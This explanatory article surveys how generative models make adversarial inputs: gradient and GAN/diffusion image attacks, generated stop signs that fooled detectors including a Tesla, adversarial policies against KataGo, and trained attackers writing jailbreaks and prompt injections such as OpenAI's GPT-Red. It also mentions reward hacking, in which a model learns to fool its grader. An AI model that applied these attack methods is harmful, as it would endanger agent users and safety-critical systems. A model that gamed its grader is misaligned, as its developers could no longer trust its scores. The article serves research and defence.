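# How generative models produce adversarial inputs that make other AI systems fail

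## Adversarial examples and chains of AI systems

An adversarial example is an input, built or selected, that an AI system gets badly wrong, even though the input often looks ordinary to a person. In the classic case, changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see makes an image classifier misidentify an object it had named correctly, often with high confidence. Language models and game-playing programs also fail on adversarial examples.

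Early researchers made adversarial inputs by numerical optimisation, calculating which change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error. People can also write them by hand, and generative models, which produce new images, text or other content, can generate them too. When a generative model's output makes a second AI system fail, the model is called the generator and the system that reads the output is called the downstream system. Evidence about one source of adversarial inputs does not automatically apply to another, since an optimiser can find pixel patterns that an image generator would never produce.

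### Two definitions

Take an input x with the correct label y, and a model with parameters θ. The loss J(θ, x, y) is the number that training drives down, and it is high when the model's answer is far from y. The standard adversarial example is x + d, where the change d solves this problem:

maximise J(θ, x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every element i

The limit ε caps the change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason for such a cap: an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. They also gave a one-step approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each element and multiplies by ε:

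d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Software then clips the result to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change, though people can still read the digits easily. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The models are now old, but the method is still a standard reference point.

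Computing that gradient normally requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and has to search by trial and error or develop the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and then use it on the target. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds on a target it was not developed on. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to near-linear behaviour common to many models.

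A second definition drops the original input altogether. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, proposed attacks in which the whole image is new and only its meaning to a person is fixed. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) writes their definition as the set

{x ∈ O : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

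where O is the domain of images, f is the classifier and o is the oracle, in practice a human judgement of what the image shows. To find members of the set, Song and colleagues trained an image generator that produces pictures of a requested class. They then searched over the generator's internal input for pictures that were likely under the generative model and that the target classifier got wrong, and human evaluators confirmed that the pictures belonged to the class. So a generative model made these inputs, with a numerical search steering it.

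The generated pictures got past adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They also got past certified defences, which give a mathematical guarantee for every point within a small distance of a given image. That guarantee does not apply to these pictures because they were generated from scratch, without starting from a given image.

### Why small changes add up

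A system is fragile if its output can change greatly when its input changes in a way that should not matter. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it reads the 10,000 pixel values of a 100 by 100 grey image, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products. It assigns one label if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below.

A linear classifier might give each of an image's 10,000 inputs a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and choose the label by whether the total score is positive or negative. If every input with a positive weight goes up by 0.01 and every input with a negative weight goes down by 0.01, each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so an image that scored −0.6 now scores +0.4 and gets the opposite label.

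If each pixel moves in a random direction instead, most of the movements cancel. The typical shift is then 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller, although every pixel has changed by as much as before. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root, so the gap widens as the number of inputs increases. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of the aligned shift as ε·m·n, for n inputs that each change by ε and weights of average size m.

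Tests with random noise reveal little about fragility because a system can withstand thousands of random disturbances and still fail on one aligned with its gradient. Training on random noise also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on randomly disturbed digits, fast gradient sign attacks still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no protection.

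Deep networks are not linear, however, and researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the line from a normal image to its adversarial version, and found significantly more non-linearity in that direction than in random ones. If the linear explanation were right, both images would lie in a single linear region, but they did not. The worked example shows that many negligible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish why deep networks are fragile.

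### From a wrong label to a catastrophic output

Many deployed AI products are now chains in which one model's output is another's input. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain. A preprocessor rewrites the user's query, and a retrieval step adds documents to it. An agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a file system or email, then splits the job into parts and calls the tools. Another language model turns the results into an answer, and a guard model checks that answer before the user sees it.

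They also distinguish a remote attacker, who can only send queries or add files, from a privileged one, who may have a model's weights or control part of the chain. A remote attacker often cannot send input directly to the later models, but the earlier models can, because their outputs become the later models' inputs.

A chain of AI systems can turn an ordinary error rate into a serious risk even if no model in it gets worse. Suppose a classifier labels a fake invoice as genuine. If a clerk reviews the label, correcting the error takes a minute. If the label goes straight to an agent with authority to make payments, the money leaves the account. The classifier makes the same mistake in both cases, but the harm depends on the authority of the system that reads its answer. An output is catastrophic if acting on it does serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as deleting files or leaking credentials.

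False sensor readings can make a robot fail physically. In the humanoid experiments of *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents developed attack and defence programs in response to each other. All 16 unattacked runs reached the goal, eight with defence programs running and eight without, while attacks on the undefended robot disrupted 30 of 40 runs. In one case, false readings from the motion sensor were enough to make the robot fall. Other attacks injected motor commands directly, so not all 30 disruptions were failures of perception.

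### The four routes

Generative models come to defeat other AI systems by four routes, and they differ in whether anybody has to want the failure.

1. A generator built to fool a vision system. Someone trains or steers an image generator until its pictures defeat a classifier or an object detector, as Song and colleagues did. This takes a hostile person, or a tester playing the part of one.
2. A language model that writes attacks. The result may be a jailbreak, which makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse, or a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a language model trained for exactly this job, as a sparring partner for a defending model. Again somebody has to set the attacker to work.
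3. A model that learns to fool its grader. Developers often use one model, the judge, to score another's answers, and train the second on the scores. If some answers score well without doing the task, training will favour them, a result known as reward hacking. No hostile person is needed.
4. An output that relays an attack. An agent reads a planted instruction, and the message or file it produces carries that instruction on to the next agent. Somebody hostile usually writes the original text. The people running the agents that pass it along need have no bad intent at all.

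Screening users for malice does not protect against a model that has learned to fool its grader. It also offers only weak protection against attacks relayed through an agent, because that agent's user is typically innocent.

### Superhuman skill and the Go results

The board game Go is a hard test of whether AI systems become less fragile as they become more capable, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn in an adversarial setting from the start.

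*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and chooses its moves with a tree search. Players measure the search effort per move in "visits", and the researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

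The team froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, since it falls between black-box and white-box. The adversary started with random weights and trained against successively later versions of KataGo, then against versions with more search.

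The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by luring it into passing too early. With a hard-coded rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games that followed. The team then trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one exploits a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

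This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search lowered its win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. Its moves come from a network trained by trial and reward, not from a generative model of text or images, although it does compose a new sequence for every game.

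Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should lose every game against such programs. This is an example of attacker transfer, in which a trained attacking model succeeds against new targets by making new inputs for them.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. Other players reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. All these programs evidently shared the weakness, and a human who understood the attack could apply it to other programs far better than the network that had discovered it.

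In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, starting a small fraction of training games from cyclic positions. The updated program resisted the original adversary well, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The team then alternated attack and defence over nine rounds. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against, but the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, beat it in 42% of games at the same search effort.

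The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The transformer program was weaker to begin with, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at half that search effort. The result is therefore better evidence about the architecture than about how well skill protects a program. It shows that convolution is not the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

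Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results for a network that combines the two designs. The attack's estimated chance of working fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they measured this on 24 existing games. Tseng and colleagues had found that resisting a known attack is the easier part, so the more important test is against a new adversary trained to beat the new network.

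KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, which The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported as historic. Before the match Shin had said that beating an AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. By contrast, Pelrine, an expert using the cyclic attack, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win, though the versions and settings differ.

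The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not describe the 2026 program. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But recent language models show no sign of steady improvement from one release to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the success rate of automated attacks fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on its successor, Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next point release.

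## Image generators that fool classifiers and detectors

Attackers usually build adversarial images by optimising the change to each photograph separately. They can instead train a generative model once against a particular classifier, and the model can then turn any photograph into an attack in a single pass. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*.

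### Training a network to attack in one pass

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to rewrite an image x so that a fixed classifier f would give it a label t of the attacker's choosing. Over the whole training set, g's weights adjust to minimise

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where L₂ measures the distance between its two arguments. The first term keeps the rewritten image close to the original. In the second, r(f(x), t) is the classifier's original output with label t moved to the top and the other labels left in their old order, so g learns to change the answer while disturbing little else. The weight β sets the balance. On handwritten digits, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate of one generator from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits came out less faithful to the originals.

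Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network to make the results look real. Their system, AdvGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a change G(x), which AdvGAN adds to the image. The discriminator D tries to tell altered images from untouched ones. The target classifier f stays frozen throughout. The full objective has three terms:

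L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The first term does the fooling:

L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]

Here E is the average over training images, and ℓ_f is the loss used to train the target classifier, calculated as if the attacker's label t were correct. This loss is low when the classifier assigns t a high probability, so minimizing it trains the generator to cause that misclassification.

The second term makes the altered images look real:

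L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is untouched. The discriminator learns to assign high values to untouched images and low values to altered ones, while the generator learns to produce altered images that the discriminator accepts as untouched.

The third term penalises large changes:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

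The attacker sets a threshold c, and the objective penalizes only the part of a change's size above c. If c is 2, a change of size 1.5 adds no penalty and a change of size 3 adds a penalty of 1. The weights α and β set how much realism and size matter relative to fooling the target. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the full objective reached a 98.3% success rate, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator term.

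None of the three terms in AdvGAN's loss measures what a person sees, so the method relies on the change being too small to alter the object. That assumption held up well on photographs. Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs by at most 1% of the pixel range, and all 100 fooled Inception v3, an undefended classifier. They then showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

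### What a trained generator saves

Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 attacks on digits and small photographs took more than three hours with image-by-image optimisation, 0.06 seconds with the fast gradient sign method and under 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN. The AdvGAN time excludes training the generator, so the method is useful for producing many attacks on one target but makes little sense for a single image.

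AdvGAN needs the target model's weights only while its generator is being trained, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". The fast gradient sign method has to calculate a gradient through those weights for every new image.

An attacker without the target's weights can train a copy on the target's outputs and attack the copy. This works poorly if the copy is trained only on ordinary images, because it may classify altered images differently from the target. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the generator against the copy and updating the copy on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. Against one classifier of small photographs, this raised the success rate from 10.3% to 78.5%.

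A generator trained to fool one classifier is less reliable against others. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators succeeded 82.5% of the time against its original target and between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time against four other classifiers. One of the four differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights, and the generator fooled it 15.7% of the time.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) tried a realism loss like AdvGAN's but dropped it because it gave worse results. They limited the size of the change to each image by multiplying the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖output‖), which scales any change larger than ε down to ε. Producing a change took 0.28 milliseconds per image.

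The generator can also produce a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that works on most photographs. It takes one random pattern as input and is trained until its output, added to almost any picture, changes the classifier's answer. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, such patterns changed the answers of three classifiers 93.9%, 94.9% and 79.5% of the time. An earlier method, which built the pattern by numerical optimisation, did better only on the third classifier, with rates of 90.3%, 84.5% and 88.5%. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. Across ten randomly chosen labels, a universal pattern produced the desired label for 52.0% of photographs, while changes tailored to each photograph did so for 89.1%.

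All of these rates come from undefended classifiers. When Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN's images on adversarially trained classifiers, the success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on digits and between 13.9% and 29.5% on small photographs. AdvGAN still beat the competing attacks in nearly every comparison. The images had been made to fool the undefended versions, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

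AdvGAN also took first place in a public contest to attack a defended digit classifier. The paper's abstract reports "92.76% accuracy", which is the accuracy the classifier kept under attack, so AdvGAN fooled it about 7% of the time. With access to the classifier's weights, AdvGAN fooled it about 11% of the time.

### Searching a generator for a picture that fools

Song and colleagues' unrestricted attack, which generates the whole picture, leaves the generator's weights alone and searches over z, the list of random numbers that the generator turns into a picture. For a generator g, a target classifier f, a true class s and a wrong label t, the search minimises

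−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

The first term is small when the target gives the wrong label. The second keeps each of the m numbers in z near a random starting point z⁰, because the search might otherwise keep arriving at the same picture for each class. The third uses a separate classifier c to check that the picture still belongs to its true class. Song and colleagues expected c to be a useful check because it would make different mistakes from f. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that a picture can satisfy c without looking realistic to a person, so the method still depends on human evaluation.

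For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures that a certified classifier got wrong. Five online workers labelled each picture, and the majority chose the intended digit for 88.8% of them. The classifier's certificate, which covers only small changes to existing images, guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. Every picture in the test had already fooled the classifier, so the 88.8% is the share that workers accepted and does not reflect how many searches failed. It was much lower for some digits, at only 57.3% for pictures meant to be a 1.

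The attack had to make adversarially trained classifiers output a chosen wrong label, and its success rate ranged from 84.2% on house numbers to 91.1% on faces classified by gender. Conventional attacks, which make small changes to an image, succeeded 20.5% of the time against the same face classifier. The two face results are not strictly comparable, because the conventional attack had a tight limit on the size of its changes but counted as successful if it produced any wrong label.

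People recognised these pictures but could often tell they were artificial. When Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a real one, workers picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time in one test and 78.2% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Conventional attacks strong enough to fool the same classifiers as often were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. An attack on an automatic filter with no human reviewer can succeed even if any person would call the image fake, as long as its content is still clear to the people the attacker wants to reach.

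### Steering a diffusion model

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many text-to-image systems. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps, and an attacker can intervene at each step.

*ScoreAdv* (2025) does this in two moves. The diffusion model first takes its ordinary step and produces a slightly cleaner image x̄. The attack then nudges that image towards the wrong label t, using the gradient of the target classifier. In simplified form, with s as the size of the nudge:

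x = x̄ + s · ∇ log f(t | x̄)

The result goes into the next denoising step. Ordinary image generation uses almost the same method to make a picture look more like the class a user asked for. The attack steers the picture towards the wrong class instead, while the diffusion model keeps making it look more natural.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several variations. One aims for the boundary between the true class and the wrong one, so that the pictures resemble natural mistakes. Another alters an existing photograph, using a map of its most important regions to protect them from change. The survey reports that this second method, published in 2023, had success rates near 100% against leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. The targets included classifiers of small photographs, faces and ImageNet pictures.

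Defended classifiers are trained to resist small pixel changes, and a diffusion attack can make larger ones, so a near-perfect success rate against them is not decisive. The rate also doesn't measure whether people still see the original object. If the attack changes a picture of a dog so much that it becomes a picture of a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" is correct.

These attacks no longer require the target's weights either. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses the target's confidence scores to steer the denoising, so the attacker only has to send it images. The paper reports more effective attacks and better image quality than the strongest methods that develop an image on a surrogate model, including against adversarially trained classifiers. An advantage is expected, because only the new method gets feedback from the target.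 An operator could therefore make the attack harder by limiting queries or hiding confidence scores.

*SCOOTER* (2025), the best human test of this kind of work, found less favourable results. It compared six unrestricted attacks using 346 participants and collected more than 34,000 ratings of real and adversarial images. Three of the attacks used diffusion models and three shifted an image's colours. None produced images that people could not tell from real ones. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), consistently flagged the images from four of the six. *SCOOTER* tested whether an image looks authentic, which is stricter than testing whether its subject is recognisable, so an attack could fail this test and still pass the one that Song and colleagues used.

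Attackers can use the same idea to make a printable patch that disrupts an object detector, a system that finds and labels objects. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to search for a patch that looks like an ordinary picture but still interferes with detection. The text prompt keeps the patch's subject recognisable. When the researchers removed the prompt from the search, they could make a patch that attacked equally well only if it no longer looked natural.

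### Images that fool detectors without an optimised attack

In all the attacks described so far, an optimiser uses the target or a stand-in for it. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked whether text-to-image models produce adversarial images without such an optimiser, a tendency they call the "natural attack capability".

Song and colleagues wanted pictures that people recognise but a classifier gets wrong. Sato and colleagues instead wanted pictures in which a detector finds a stop sign but people do not. They picked four features that people use to recognise an object: its shape, colour, text and surface pattern. Their prompts named the object but asked for one or more of these features to be wrong, for example a stop sign in the wrong colour. They did not use a detector's gradients or scores at any point in the process.

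The researchers generated 50 stop sign images for each of the 16 combinations of features, and also tested fire hydrants and horses. The images came from three diffusion models: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. They ran the images through five detectors and counted a detection when the confidence was at least 0.5. In a separate study, 82 people recruited online answered yes or no to whether the object was in the picture. The table gives the share of stop sign images in which the detectors found a stop sign, averaged over the five detectors, and the share of yes answers from people.

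| What the prompt changed | DALL-E 2: detectors | Stable Diffusion 2: detectors | DeepFloyd IF: detectors | DeepFloyd IF: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

The paper's headline figures come from the row for text, where the detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the pictures and 93% of people saw none. These figures cover different sets of images. The 88% is an average over all the pictures made with that change, while the people saw three pictures per prompt, which the researchers had picked from images that had already fooled at least one detector.

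The human answers are also hard to interpret, because only 65% of people said yes to photographs of real stop signs. Many participants evidently applied a strict or confused standard, so a "no" is weaker evidence than it appears. The drop from 56% for ordinary generated signs to 7% for signs with the wrong text is still large, and it is the better measure of the change's effect.

It is also debatable whether the detectors were wrong. A red octagon on a post with the wrong word on it has most of the features of a stop sign, and a cautious driver might well slow down for it. The pictures with all four features changed are stronger evidence of error, since they leave little for a person to recognise. Detection rates for these pictures were 28% and 32% for two of the generators and only 6% for DALL-E 2. The rates also varied widely between detectors. On DeepFloyd IF's pictures, YOLOv3 found a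 stop sign 60% of the time and its successor YOLOv5 never did.

Sato and colleagues report results for the other objects in a supplement to the paper's 2024 conference version. With every tested feature changed, the average detection rate for fire hydrants was 47% on DeepFloyd IF's pictures but only 3% and 4% on those from the other two generators. For horses, the rate ranged from 9% to 53%. The researchers chose the three objects partly because early tests gave relatively high rates for them. In a wider test on 15 kinds of object, the median rate stayed above zero for each generator.

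Image classifiers did worse than detectors. They labelled at least 47% of the fully altered stop sign pictures as stop signs, and up to 78% of those from DeepFloyd IF. Part of the gap may arise because a detector can return no result. A classifier that must label every picture may output "stop sign" because the other labels fit even less well.

Sato and colleagues suspect that diffusion models reproduce "non-robust features", patterns that help a network predict a label but mean nothing to a person. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such patterns. Both recognised 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs. On the fully altered ones, the first fell to 78% and the second to 61%, as the theory predicts. But the second classifier still recognised most of the altered signs, even though it had far fewer of these patterns to rely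 on. The same test failed for horses because the second classifier could not reliably recognise even ordinary horses. The researchers say their evidence does not settle the cause.

They also tested whether the generators and detectors agree because both learned from the same photographs. They split three small image collections in half and trained generators and classifiers on matching or different halves. The classifiers' accuracy on the generated images differed by at most four percentage points between the two setups, so shared training images are an unlikely explanation, at least for models this small.

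### Printing, distance and newer detectors

An attack that works on a digital file may not work on a physical object in front of a camera. In 2017, researchers used numerical optimisation to alter physical stop signs so that classifiers misread them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that ordinary detectors still found those signs fairly well under a variety of conditions. The earlier tests had cropped each photograph to the sign before passing it to the classifier. An attacker would need to fool a car's detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene.

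Sato and colleagues tried to make a Tesla Model 3 detect a stop sign where there was none. They printed 11 generated images on normal paper, taped the sheets together and held them up to the windshield cameras. Eight of the 11 images (73%) made a stop sign appear on the driver's monitor. Some of the images were blue, pink or green, and several were not octagons, so a simple resemblance to a real sign does not explain the result.

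The 73% success rate comes from 11 prints that the researchers chose for their high confidence scores on other detectors, especially YOLOv5, the hardest of the five to fool. It therefore does not estimate how often such images work. Most of the successful prints also needed carefully written prompts, though two came from simply asking Google's Duet image generator for a stop sign and did not look like one. Generative models made every image and nobody ran an optimiser against the car, but people still searched for good images. DeepFloyd IF, the generator used for the headline figures of 88% and 93%, contributed one print to the test, and it failed.

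The test recorded what the monitor displayed. A false icon is a labeling error, which would become dangerous if it made the car brake hard in traffic. Sato and colleagues found that the prints worked less reliably at different distances. They concluded that the prints may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car, but could not rule out an effect. They informed Tesla before publishing.

Later papers disagree about how well the method works outside the laboratory. *MAGIC* (2024) reports practical obstacles to using it in the real world and presents a system of cooperating language-model agents that generates patches to suit their surroundings. By contrast, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites Sato and colleagues as finding that images from text-to-image models are by nature highly robust in the physical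 world. That goes further than the original result, given the trouble with distance and the small number of prints.

Sato and colleagues repeated the digital test with the newer YOLOv8, then among the best detectors available, and found it generally easier to fool than YOLOv5, particularly with DALL-E 2's pictures. They did not test image compression separately, so the printed signs are the main evidence that these images can still fool detectors after losing detail.

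One obvious defence is to check the text on a sign, since a stop sign without the word "stop" is suspicious. When Sato and colleagues tried this with standard text-recognition software, it caught 92% of DeepFloyd IF's pictures with the wrong text and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. The catch rate fell as low as 40% when the picture also had another wrong feature. The 2025 traffic sign study tested ContraNet, an existing detector of adversarial images, which caught the generated signs that had no text but missed those that did, even though people might not be able to read that text. The researchers suggest training sign recognisers to pay more attention to text, so that attackers would need more convincing lettering on their fake signs.

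## Language models that write attacks on other language models

Most of the image generators described above learned from gradients that ran back through the target classifier. Text attackers can rarely use this method, because the weights of most commercial language models are secret and words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Language models that attack other language models therefore learn mostly by trial and error. The attacking model writes an attack, the target responds, and a score records whether the attack worked.

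### From test questions to trained attackers

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another, while a classifier flagged harmful answers. They were red-teaming the second model, which means attacking it to find its faults before someone else does. They also trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward.

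Later methods had the attacking model revise its prompts. In PAIR, a method from 2023, the attacking model reads the target's reply and a grade from a judge, then rewrites its prompt and tries again. TAP, from the same year, explores several rewrites at once, arranged as a tree. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker a fixed number of queries to its target. The attacker succeeded more often when each attempt could build on the last reply than when the attempts were independent, and the gap widened with more queries.

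PAIR and TAP must restart their search for every new case. Reinforcement learning moves most of that work into training, so the trained attacker can write a new attack for each case. Developers can also use this attacker to produce attacks in bulk for adversarial training. Several earlier defences were trained on template-based or handwritten injections, and *PIPETTE* (2026) argues that resisting stronger attacks requires training on a broader set.

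Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, because an attacker that has found one reliable trick gets no extra reward for finding another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but not both. They split the task into two steps, the first of which was to generate a varied list of goals for the attacks. According to *PIPETTE*, recent methods discourage repetition by comparing the surface wording of the attacks, though an attacker could pass this check by rewording the same trick.

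The training objective itself is short. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, write it for prompt injection as

maximise over φ: E_z E_p [ r_M(z, p) ], with p drawn from π_φ(· | z)

Here z is a test case, made up of a user's request, the outside material the agent will read and the action the attack is meant to cause. The attacking model π_φ, with weights φ, reads a description of the case and writes an injection p, which goes into the outside material. The reward r_M(z, p) is 1 if the target M carries out that action and 0 otherwise. The two E's average over test cases and over the injections π_φ might write, so the expression is the attacker's success rate on a single try.

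Unlike AdvGAN's loss, this objective has no term for looking natural. It also doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, although users have less reason to check what else the agent did when their task gets done. *Learning to Inject* (2026) adds a second reward for completing the user's task. To use this reward, the attacker must be able to see whether the task was completed. That is realistic on the attacker's own test system or for a developer testing its own model, but much less so against a stranger's agent.

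### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the company's commercial browser agent. The attacker could test a draft injection in a simulator, read how the agent would react, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, and revise the draft before submitting it. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from this system and released it to all Atlas users.

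GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time by playing against each other. Wallace and colleagues say the training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind a recent production GPT-5 model.

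Each round starts with an ordinary job for an agent, such as searching the web or repairing code. The training system chooses a defender, a malicious goal and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result or the body of an email. The goal might be to leak a key or delete a directory. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks give GPT-Red zero reward if it broke the rules, for instance by altering something an outsider could not reach. Otherwise, the defender does its job with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the malicious goal succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and still completes the job, a condition that keeps it from doing well by refusing to do anything.

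The paper calls GPT-Red's access black-box, but GPT-Red gets more information than most outsiders would. It usually sees the user's latest message, and after a test it sometimes sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders. Attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests it was adapting to each. Training both sides together also helped. Attackers that trained alone got better against their own opponent but worse against others. Defenders improved fastest when they trained against an attacker that was also learning, and they ended up more robust than those that faced an attacker with fixed weights.

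OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the finished attacker with human red-teamers. The test used GPT-5.1 as the target and reused scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people planted prompt injections for AI agents. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but it had trained against models from the same family as GPT-5.1.

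GPT-Red's lead over the human testers comes partly from being able to try attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the testers when writing a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with queries, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red does not outperform people in every respect, since a person may think of a scenario or kind of attack that it would not generate.

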